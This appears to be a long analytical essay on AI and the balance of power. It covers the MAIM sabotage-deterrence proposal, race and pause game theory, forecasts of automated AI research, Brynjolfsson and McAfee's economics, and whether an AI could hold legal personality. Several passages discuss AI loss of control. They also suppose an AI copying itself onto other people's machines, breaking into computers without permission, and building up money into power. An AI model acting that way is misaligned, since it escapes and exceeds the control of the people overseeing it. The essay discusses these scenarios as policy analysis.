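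This route requires neither a decisive lead nor an AI that seeks power. It could happen even if every system did what its owner asked. It also fits awkwardly with the idea of an independent actor, because there might be no entity that passed the four tests. France and Japan, for example, would still sign treaties and balance against each other, but AI systems would make most of their decisions. People could in principle take those decisions back as long as they kept the legal authority and the skills. Whether they could do so in practice is an open question, because a country that did it alone might fall behind the others.

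### Deterrence by sabotage

States are unlikely to let a rival reach a decisive advantage without responding. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this expectation. It calls the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Schmidt, one of Kissinger's co-authors, and Wang, whom Lawfare introduced in a podcast as the head of Scale AI, both came from the industry that the proposal discusses. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

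The argument is that a monopoly on superintelligence would threaten the survival of every other great power, and that these powers know this and watch for it. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide or bury, and many laboratories have weak security. A state that made a bid for dominance should therefore expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which should discourage it from trying. The available measures escalate from spying to covert interference with a training run, then to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. The proposal includes building these centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. According to the proposal, this is a description of a dynamic that may soon exist and does not advocate attacks.

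MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only loosely. Nuclear deterrence is a threat to punish an attack after it happens, while MAIM is a threat to disable an AI system before its owner can use it. Because of this difference, Hendrycks and Khoja argue, MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, a possibility that critics had raised as an objection. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

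Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes one of the stronger objections, that states cannot see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts. A state might therefore miss a real breakthrough, or attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service. Spying would also cause trouble, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal it.

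Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would change a determined rival's mind. A government that abandons its programme out of fear loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and that fortifying them would reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a way to delay a rival, but in making it they concede much of the argument that the threat would not deter one.

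There is also a dispute about red lines. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what deterrence of this kind requires, including red lines that others can monitor, a credible ability to carry out the threat and the will to do it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the red line, meaning that a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without people. David Abecassis, another critic, objected that recursion might be over in days or weeks, before anybody could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have recursion taking months to years, and that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no one has taken down the American power grid.

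Wildeford is sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The objection about visibility seems the most damaging to attempts to copy nuclear deterrence, because both sides in the Cold War could count missiles, and a software change did not make a missile ten times more powerful overnight. Sabotage is also a threat to governments that own data centres, whereas an AI that had already copied itself onto other people's machines would present no single target.

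### Racing, pausing and riding it out

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) examines how the rivalry could end if no international arrangement stops dangerous AI development. It looks mainly at scenarios in which AI automates the key bottlenecks in AI research. In these scenarios, every strategically important capability comes to depend on a single factor, how good a country's best AI is at AI research. Superpowers therefore race, and the race ends in one of three ways: one superpower achieves permanent dominance, a country that is falling behind attacks to prevent this and starts a major war, or the winner loses control of its AI, which leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

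Middle powers would be in a weak position. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea make things that the AI supply chain needs, so they could delay a superpower's programme until it had built its own supply chain. According to the paper, that would take a handful of years. A nuclear-armed middle power could threaten war, but the threat would hardly work if nobody could define how far AI development must go to trigger it. The remaining option is "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a war and afterwards respects its ally's sovereignty. Segal describes more hopeful middle powers, which expect that using AI widely in their economies may matter as much as inventing it, but he doubts that their plans would survive if AI began to develop better AI.

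The three grim endings follow fairly directly from the assumptions that one factor determines everything and that nobody can agree to stop. The paper partly acknowledges this by treating a plateau in AI progress as a separate case, for which it cannot offer detailed forecasts. Its conclusions are best read as a warning about what those assumptions imply.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) questions the assumption that states cannot agree to stop. It uses game theory to show that under some conditions a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a government values winning the race at 100, losing it at −100, a mutual pause at 0 and a loss of control at −1,000, whoever causes it. If its rival pauses and the chance of losing control is 5 per cent, racing is worth 45 on average, so the government will race. At 20 per cent,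 racing is worth −120, so it does better to pause too. But if the rival races, and the risk of losing control is the same whether or not the government joins in, pausing only makes defeat certain. Fear of losing control can therefore make a pause stable, provided that each side can check on the other, which neither can yet do reliably.

Other proposals accept that superintelligence may come and try to make coming second less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry and proposes making a country resilient enough to survive a rival's head start. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) favours mutual restraint and assurance over threats of preventive war. Resilience directly challenges the most important premise, that a lead in superintelligence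 would be decisive, because a rival's lead is less decisive against a country that can absorb a shock and recover.

### The case that institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view behind these arguments, which treats AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal" because people and institutions decide how fast it spreads and what it may do, and because its large effects on the economy and society take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not mean that AI is minor.

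Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with Bostrom rests on the distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. An AI that plans brilliantly but cannot spend money or issue orders has great capability but little power. People give an AI power by granting it access, and they can keep that access narrow, monitor its use and build in ways to shut the system off. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore treat control as closer to ordinary safety engineering, much of which does not depend on getting the AI's aims right. If they are correct, capability would not by itself give an AI a decisive lead, and the premise about its aims becomes less frightening.

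In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan updated the argument. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change limits the pace of social transformation more than capability does. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe.

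They also test recursion, the idea that AI could do the research that improves AI. Most measurements of AI's research ability use tasks where success is easy to check, and AI has improved rapidly on those. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first experiments, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. On this evidence, a laboratory could automate much of its coding and still need people to decide which questions were worth asking.

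The same reasoning applies to war. An army that receives a much better drone design still has to buy the drones, train people to use them and work out how to combine them with its other forces. Rivals can watch this happen, and if it takes ten years to turn the lead into armed force, they have that long to react. Mitre's point that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it also applies here.

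The most direct reply is that AI laboratories are an exception. They need no clinical trial before changing how they do research, and their staff are eager to use the tools they are building. Recursive self-improvement could therefore run to completion while hospitals and armies went on much as before, and institutional checks would then have to restrain a far more capable system than the ones they were designed for. The rejected papers are evidence against this, but they record what agents could do at one moment, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment as models improve.

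Competition also weakens the rules that slow the adoption of AI. Regulators can take years to approve a drug because no enemy is about to use it against them. A government that believed a rival was weeks from a decisive lead might waive its own rules, as governments do in wartime. And an AI that could break into computers could get access without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will also have AI, which seems right for well-run banks but less obviously so for others.

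Hendrycks and Khoja reply instead that states cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about recursion. This is a good reason to prepare, but it could also justify preparing for almost any disaster that a few companies took seriously.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that this disagreement creates a volatile environment, because some governments will treat AI as a winner-take-all contest while others will not. If a government that takes the normal view builds a data centre as a commercial investment, its neighbour might see a bid for world domination and start planning to disable it.

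### Forecasts and the records behind them

Automating AI research might turn a small lead into a large one, so forecasts of when that will happen matter most here. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than replace its automated ones with the best humans in the world. All the forecasters now think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

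The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues turned this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI and used it in several models. A simple extrapolation put the arrival of a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Another, based on company staff's estimates of how much AI sped up their work, gave mid-2028, and their fullest model gave a median of February 2027. The methods agree fairly well, though several rely on data from the same company.

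The group's forecasts have erred in both directions. Their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, depicted AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. That was too fast, since Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found measurable quantities progressing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. Their later forecasts were too slow. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought Kokotajlo's date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their timelines slightly again. Even their most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration they inferred in November. Forecasters who keep revising in one direction have probably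 been reacting too little to the evidence, though the next surprise could go the other way.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the forecasts of a wider group with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also underestimated progress, forecasting that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics. Todd reports that AI seems to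 have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had none. AI companies' revenue, though, grew faster than superforecasters expected. So far, AI capabilities have advanced faster than predicted, but their effects on society as a whole have not exceeded predictions. Kapoor and colleagues would expect this, but the first stage of recursive improvement confined to laboratories would look the same, so this pattern does not favour either view.

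Everyone in this debate has a stake in it. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in frontier development, and short timelines make a pause more urgent. Company leaders need investors. Todd has argued publicly since March 2025 that AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility, and Kapoor and colleagues announced their position alongside a new research organisation based on it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that private American firms have used the story of a race with China to attract resources and push for lighter regulation. These interests are a reason to give scored predictions more weight than statements of belief, and people who expected fast progress have scored better on capability.

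Predicting when AI researchers will outperform humans does not establish when anyone would gain a decisive advantage. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trained such a system soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Such theft would make it harder for any state to keep a monopoly, because a follower would catch up by copying. It would also give a second government a system that its makers did not know how to control, and that government would be under pressure to use it quickly.

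## What Brynjolfsson and McAfee's economics implies for the balance of power

The best-known economic account of digital technology is *The Second Machine Age* (2014), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The ease of copying that makes a lead in AI hard to protect is also central to their account. They argue that computers are now multiplying mental power as steam engines multiplied muscle power. The book covers the effects on output, wages and profits, mostly in the United States. It contains very little about relations between states, so drawing conclusions about the balance of power requires steps that Brynjolfsson and McAfee did not take.

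### Exponential, digital and combinatorial

Brynjolfsson and McAfee describe the new technology as exponential, digital and combinatorial. They illustrate exponential growth with an old story in which the inventor of chess asks a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. After *n* squares the ruler owes 2ⁿ − 1 grains. By square 32, halfway through the board, the debt is about 4.3 billion grains, which a large field can supply. By square 64 it is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which at 25 milligrams a grain is more than 800 years of the world's present rice harvest. Each square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together.

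They then apply the board to computing. They start in 1958, when American statisticians began to count information technology as a category of business investment, and assume that computing power doubles every 18 months. Thirty-two doublings take 48 years, so the second half of the board begins in 2006. At that rate, computing power would have doubled another 13 times by the end of 2026, multiplying it by about 8,000. The start date is a little arbitrary, the doubling may not continue, and twice the computing power need not do twice as much useful work. But the story explains why a machine might be hopeless at driving or translation for decades and then become good at it within a few years.

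"Digital" refers to the economics of copying. Once a map or a piece of music is a file, another copy costs almost nothing, is exact, and takes nothing away from people who already have one. "Combinatorial" means that inventions combine earlier ones. The book's example is Waze, a navigation service that combined the smartphone, satellite positioning and a social network so that drivers' phones report traffic to one another. Ten building blocks can make 45 pairs, and a hundred can make 4,950. Brynjolfsson and McAfee follow the economist Martin Weitzman in concluding that possible ideas do not run out, and that growth is limited by people's ability to sort through and test them.

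### Bounty and spread

Brynjolfsson and McAfee use "bounty" for the growth in total wealth that technology brings and "spread" for the widening gaps in who gets it. They expect both at once and reject the view that the bounty will be large enough for the spread not to matter.

One cause of spread is the winner-take-all market. A bricklayer who is 90 per cent as good as the best in town will earn about 90 per cent as much, because the best bricklayer can only build one wall at a time. A navigation app that is 90 per cent as good as the best one may earn nothing, because the best one can serve everybody. Network effects, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, increase the winner's lead. Incomes in such markets tend to follow a power law, with a few very high earners and many low ones. If five musicians earn 100, 10, 5, 3 and 2, the average is 24 and four of the five earn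 less than that. A country's average income can therefore rise while the income of its typical household does not.

In their 2014 *Foreign Affairs* article *New World Order*, Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Spence give an extreme case. Fourteen people created the photo-sharing service Instagram and sold it after a year and a half for nearly $750 million. Kodak, a photography company that had employed about 145,000 people at its peak, had gone bankrupt a few months earlier.

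The other cause of spread that matters for states is the shift of income from labour to capital. When a firm replaces a clerk with software, the money it paid the clerk goes instead to whoever owns the software, or to customers as lower prices.

### Countries that compete on cheap labour

*New World Order*, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote with Michael Spence, an economist who has studied growth in developing countries, extends their argument to other countries. Globalisation had been good for countries with many low-paid workers, because low wages were one of the most reliable ways for a poor country to attract foreign investment. If someone in China can do the same job as someone in the United States for less, firms move the job to China, and the gap between the two wages narrows.

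Automation threatens that strategy because a robot can cost less than even a low-paid worker. The jobs that firms sent abroad were often routine ones, such as joining two parts of a keyboard, and these are the easiest to automate. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones in China, employed more than a million people and was already adding robots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that "offshoring is often only a way station on the road to automation". They expected firms to move work that no longer needed cheap labour close to their customers, where delivery is faster, and expected trouble for call centres in the developing world.

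Their prediction has had mixed results. China did automate, but largely by buying robots for its own factories. According to the International Federation of Robotics, more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 went to Chinese factories. The factories stayed in China, which became the biggest user of the machines that were expected to undercut its cheap labour.

Call centres fit the prediction somewhat better. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026) put employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. But the decline began in rich countries, and the Philippine industry association said its members had added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, *The Straits Times*, November 2026). The danger may still be ahead. *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will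 Be as Important* (RAND, 2025) warns of political unrest in regions that depend on cheap customer service if companies hand most of that work to AI agents.

### From incomes to state power

Despite its title, *New World Order* is about the ranking of labour, capital and ideas. Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closest to discussing the balance of power when they write that political power "often follows economic power", but their concern there is democracy within a country, where a rich minority may gain too much influence. They also worry about national competitiveness, because the United States is losing its lead in education and new businesses, but they do not discuss armies, alliances or coercion.

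Others have made the connection to states. The RAND commentary cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that China's productivity gain from AI could be up to 9.4 times Latin America's, and infers that AI would widen existing gaps in growth and the resulting imbalances of power. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that control over scarce links in the supply chain, such as advanced chips and the machines that make them, can give states and companies a source of power other than military superiority.

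A made-up example, which is not in the book or the article, shows how bounty and spread could change the balance of power between two countries. Its figures are illustrative.

Suppose that countries A and B each earn 100 a year. Firms in B then automate, using machines and software owned by people in A, and 20 of what B's workers used to earn goes to those owners instead. A now earns 120 and B earns 80. The technology also raises both countries' incomes by 30 per cent, to 156 for A and 104 for B. Both countries are richer, which is the bounty, but the ratio of their incomes has gone from 1:1 to 3:2. If each spends 3 per cent of its income on defence, A now spends 50 per cent more than B.

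The result is sensitive to who owns the machines, what B can tax and how well B uses the technology:

| Change to the example | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 156 | 104 | 1.50 |
| B taxes away half of the income that would have gone to A | 143 | 117 | 1.22 |
| B's economy grows by 60 per cent because it uses the machines better | 156 | 128 | 1.22 |
| People in B own the machines | 130 | 130 | 1.00 |

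When people in B own the machines, B's workers still lose 20, but the money stays in the country and the balance between the two states does not change. Spread within a country is therefore separate from spread between countries. An American warehouse that replaces American workers with American-owned robots makes the United States more unequal without taking anything from France.

Taxing the owners may be harder than it looks in the table. Segal points out that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or AI models in a dispute over tax. B would then have to choose between the tax and the 30 per cent growth.

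A country can host the machines without owning them. Ireland's output includes so much profit belonging to foreign multinationals that its statistics office publishes an alternative measure of national income. Data centres used 22 per cent of the country's electricity in 2024, according to Marciniak, and could use 31 per cent by 2034. Hosting still gives the country some leverage. Ireland's regulator now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match what they draw from the grid, and a company that refuses cannot connect.

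A's extra 56 belongs first to shareholders, and A's government does not automatically receive it. The government gains power only to the extent that it can tax the shareholders, borrow from them or direct what they do. A company and its government may also want different things, as the dispute over Starlink's coverage of Crimea showed. The example of A therefore supports a shift of power towards private owners at least as well as a shift towards their state.

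### What the figures for 2025 and 2026 show

Labour's share of income has continued to fall since 2014, at least in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues quoted an average share of 64.3 per cent between 1947 and 2000 and a low of 57.8 per cent in 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports that quarter's figure, and its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives 52.7 per cent for the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Statisticians revise these figures, so a comparison with numbers published in 2011 is approximate, but a fall of more than eleven points from the post-war average is too large for revisions to explain.

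A different measure supports the same conclusion. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports the Commerce Department's figure for pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. By this measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

AI cannot be the main cause of the decline in labour's share of income, which was well under way by 2010. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, whose work *New World Order* cites, found significant declines in 42 of the 59 countries they studied, including China, India and Mexico. They attributed about half of the decline to cheaper equipment, much of it computers. David Autor and colleagues have argued that sales have moved towards "superstar" firms, which spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages. That explanation fits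 the book's account of winner-take-all markets, but it does not depend on intelligent machines.

The bounty is harder to find in the official figures. American output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, revised up from the figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter alone, but one quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. In manufacturing it has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since 2019.

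Hourly pay after inflation rose by 0.7 per cent in the same year that output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts pay for consumer prices and output for the prices of what businesses produce. Even so, the pattern looks more like spread with ordinary bounty than spread with the great bounty that Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected.

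Segal reports that, as of May 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's clusters of the chips that train and run AI, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 per cent. American organisations produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese organisations 15 and European organisations three. The American lead over China was therefore about five to one in computing power but less than three to one in models, which suggests that a country can partly make up for having fewer chips.

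Companies are even further ahead of governments. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, against about $3.3 billion of federal money for non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The first figure includes commercial development and the second leaves out the Pentagon, but the gap is more than thirty to one and would remain even after a large correction. Nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 came from industry, up from 60 per cent the year before. Marciniak explains that this concentration sustains itself because a firm that already owns a worldwide cloud service can reserve scarce chips for its own use, spread the cost of a model over many products, and rent computers to the start-ups that compete with it.

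One important force works in the other direction. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best of these, a Chinese model, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A country without a frontier laboratory can therefore get nearly the best AI for the cost of running it, though it still has to obtain the chips.

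### Do people keep an edge in new ideas?

Brynjolfsson and McAfee were fairly confident in 2014 that people would keep their advantage in "ideation", their word for coming up with good new ideas. They had never seen a machine that was truly creative or entrepreneurial. They recommended that workers learn to work with machines, and pointed to freestyle chess, where teams of people and computers had beaten grandmasters and the strongest computers playing alone. *New World Order* predicted that ideas would be the scarcest input, while labour and ordinary capital would become cheap, and that the rewards would go to a small creative class.

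The chess example soon became outdated, because chess programs grew so strong that a human partner added little. Mathematics is a more serious test of the claim that machines do not produce new ideas, because a proof that has eluded people for decades has to contain one. Todd reported that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so the claim is wrong for at least one of the most demanding kinds of intellectual work.

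A narrower version of the claim may survive, in which people keep an edge in deciding what to work on for longer than they keep one in solving it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also repeat a remark, usually credited to Picasso, that computers are useless because they can only give answers. Mathematicians had posed the famous problems that AI solved, and had agreed long in advance on what would count as a solution. They can also check a proof line by line, whereas an investor in a new business idea has to wait and see whether customers turn up. AI agents did badly when Kapoor and colleagues asked them for whole research papers, where choosing a worthwhile question is part of the task. Still, this edge is smaller than the one Brynjolfsson and McAfee promised, and there is no obvious reason why it should be permanent.

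By the book's logic, the biggest rewards go to whatever is scarcest, so the winners would change if machines supplied the ideas. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed that software and robots would be abundant, because digital capital can be duplicated at almost no cost, and that human creativity would stay scarce. An AI that makes discoveries fits only part of this picture. Copying the model costs almost nothing, but running a thousand copies takes a thousand times as many chips as running one, and a great deal of electricity. Marciniak notes that the chips also soon become obsolete. Computing power would therefore be the scarce input, and the creative workers expected to benefit in 2014 would be as replaceable as clerks.

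This would strengthen the countries that have the computers at the expense of those that have the people. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, according to Segal, while the United States attracts the most talented. If human ideas are scarce, training or attracting researchers matters about as much as having a share of the world's chips. If a data centre can do the researchers' work, it matters less, and the 75 per cent figure matters more.

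### Power follows the spread of a technology

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, which have uses almost everywhere, as electricity does, shift the balance of power towards the country that spreads them most widely through its economy. The usual theory, by contrast, is that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting its monopoly profits.

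Ding's cases are the industrial revolutions. Germany led the world in chemicals at the end of the nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the American lead in spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to the next, which depended on large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and on shared technical standards. Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, as many people had expected it to, partly because American firms across the economy were better at putting computers to use. In each case, the advantage came from a broad base of competent people who could adapt the technology to a brewery, a bank or a railway. On this view China's standing is weaker than its best laboratories suggest, because Ding finds it much better at producing innovations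 than at spreading them.

Ding's argument weakens the inference from winner-take-all markets to winner-take-all geopolitics. In the example of A and B, the transfer of 20 happens once, whereas a difference in growth rates compounds. Suppose that after the shock A earns 156 and grows by 2 per cent a year, while B earns 104 and grows by 3 per cent because AI reaches more of its firms. B catches up in about 42 years, which is a long time to be the weaker power but similar to the periods over which Ding's great powers rose and fell.

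This conflicts less with Brynjolfsson's work than it might suggest. *The Second Machine Age* describes how factory owners first replaced the big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about thirty years later, when a new generation of managers gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later described a "productivity J-curve". Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology spend heavily at first on training and reorganisation, which official statistics mostly don't count as investment, so measured productivity looks poor before it improves. The modest American figures for 2026 fit the low part of such a curve, but they would also fit a technology that never raises productivity much, and telling the two apart takes years.

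Whether Ding's history applies to AI depends on who works out how to use it in each industry. In the normal-technology view, as in Ding's, people will do this over decades. But Ding's mechanical engineers were indispensable because a machine tool could not work out how a brewery should use it. An AI agent might be able to do that, at least for office work, and a country short of engineers could then rent their expertise along with the rest of the technology. It would then depend on the AI's owner, so ownership would still matter. Physical industries seem likely to stay closer to Ding's pattern because people would still have to rebuild the plants.

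### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson's 2022 essay *The Turing Trap* is more directly about power than the 2014 book. He objects to the goal of making AI as humanlike as possible, which he traces to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a person. AI that imitates people tends to replace them, whereas AI that does things people cannot do tends to make them more productive. Both can create wealth, but workers can insist on a share of it only if firms still need them. Otherwise, they depend on others to give them one. The trap is that people who lose their economic value also lose the political influence they might have used to change the arrangement.

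Brynjolfsson thinks that engineers, managers and governments all favour replacing workers with machines too much. Governments encourage it by often taxing wages more heavily than capital. He also considers replacement an unambitious goal, because automating existing work doesn't create new things. If an inventor had automated all the work done in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and leisure but still wouldn't have had vaccines.

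Brynjolfsson's own studies have found evidence that AI can both help workers and replace them. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that they solved 15 per cent more problems per hour after their employer gave them an AI assistant, with the largest gains among the least experienced. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The losses were concentrated where AI did the work itself and did not appear where it mainly helped people do it. The second result is less certain than the first because other changes at the time, including higher interest rates, may also have affected young workers.

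The trap also applies between countries, though Brynjolfsson's essay is mainly about people within a society. A country whose workers make something other countries need has leverage over those countries. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is the standard example. If foreign-owned machines can do what a country's workers do, its exports no longer give others a reason to respect its wishes. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar argument about citizens.

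A more recent paper by Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argues that AI removes one of the reasons for leaving decisions and ownership dispersed. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners must fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people, such as the shipper who knows which boats are half empty. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, AI can collect and process much of this local knowledge. A head office could then run its branches more closely, and perhaps a government could do the same with its provinces. In all of this work, people still hold the power, even if fewer of them do.

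### What an AI would need to hold power itself

None of these economic arguments includes a machine that owns wealth. In *The Second Machine Age* a robot is capital, and its earnings belong to its owner just as the rent from a house belongs to the landlord. However large capital's share of income becomes, this account by itself implies shifts of power only among owners, workers, companies and states. A DAO fits the account as long as people hold its tokens, because it is then another way for people to own capital together. It might worsen country B's position, since B's tax office would not know which anonymous holder to tax.

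Getting from there to an AI that holds power requires several further premises. The first is that a self-sustaining agent could earn more than it costs to run, and economics gives some reason to doubt this. Imagine that an AI does $5,000 worth of translation a month on computers that cost $500. If anybody can run a copy of the same model, competitors will offer the work for $4,000, then for $1,000, until the price barely covers the computers and the bounty goes to the customers. To build up savings, the AI would need something that others could not copy, such as a secret method, a trusted name or computers of its own. A much more capable AI might well have one of these, but an agent that runs on a freely available model starts without any.

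It would also have to decide for itself how to spend the surplus. If an AI manages a billion-dollar fund under a mandate from investors, the investors can still take the money back.

The surplus would then have to grow until states noticed. Repeated doubling, as in the chessboard story, eventually produces huge sums, but it can take a long time. An agent that began with $1,000 and doubled it every year would pass $1 billion after twenty years. That would be an extraordinary return for an investor, but $1 billion is less than 1 per cent of what American companies and funds put into AI in 2024. Theft or a sudden breakthrough could shorten the wait. Money becomes power only when it buys something a government cannot easily block or seize, such as influence over officials or control of a service that people depend on.

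The last premise is about ownership. The title of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* refers to the economist Wassily Leontief's idea that human labour might lose its importance, as horses did after the tractor arrived. Unlike horses, people can protect themselves by owning capital and voting. An AI at work today is like the horse in that it may produce far more than it consumes, but someone else is paid for its work. That will remain so unless the law lets machines own things or the AI finds a way to control money it does not legally own.

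## What the law allows an AI or a DAO to be

No country treats an AI system as a legal person, so whatever an AI earns belongs to somebody else. A DAO can become a legal person in a few places by registering as a kind of company. These are matters of domestic law, in which a legislature decides who may own property, sign contracts and go to court. International legal personality is the separate capacity to hold rights and duties under international law, for example to make treaties or bring a claim against a government. States have it in full, the United Nations has a good deal of it, and an ordinary limited company has very little.

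### Statehood

The usual definition of a state comes from the Montevideo Convention, which American countries adopted in 1933. Under it, a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

An AI has neither the population nor the territory that statehood requires. Lawyers have never counted copies of a program as a people, and the countries that host an AI's computers govern the land under them. In 1978 a court in Cologne refused to confirm that a man had exchanged his German nationality for that of the Duchy of Sealand, a disused British anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea. The judges reasoned that a platform on pillars was not a natural part of the earth's surface, and that Sealand's hundred or so citizens did not share a communal life. Both reasons would count against an AI on a floating data centre.

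The second would also count against a DAO. Its token holders are human, but they live under other governments and mostly joined to manage an asset. A DAO does better on the third criterion because it has voting rules and a treasury, though a government in the Convention's sense rules people who live in a particular place. Balaji Srinivasan's book *The Network State* (2022) proposes that online communities buy land in many places and then seek diplomatic recognition. But if a community bought a farm in France, it would only own the land, and French law would still apply there.

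An AI could negotiate with other states, and a DAO could vote to accept a treaty, but another state would have to be willing to sign it. That willingness matters more in practice than the Montevideo Convention suggests. Taiwan has a population, territory and an elected government, but only about a dozen states recognise it.

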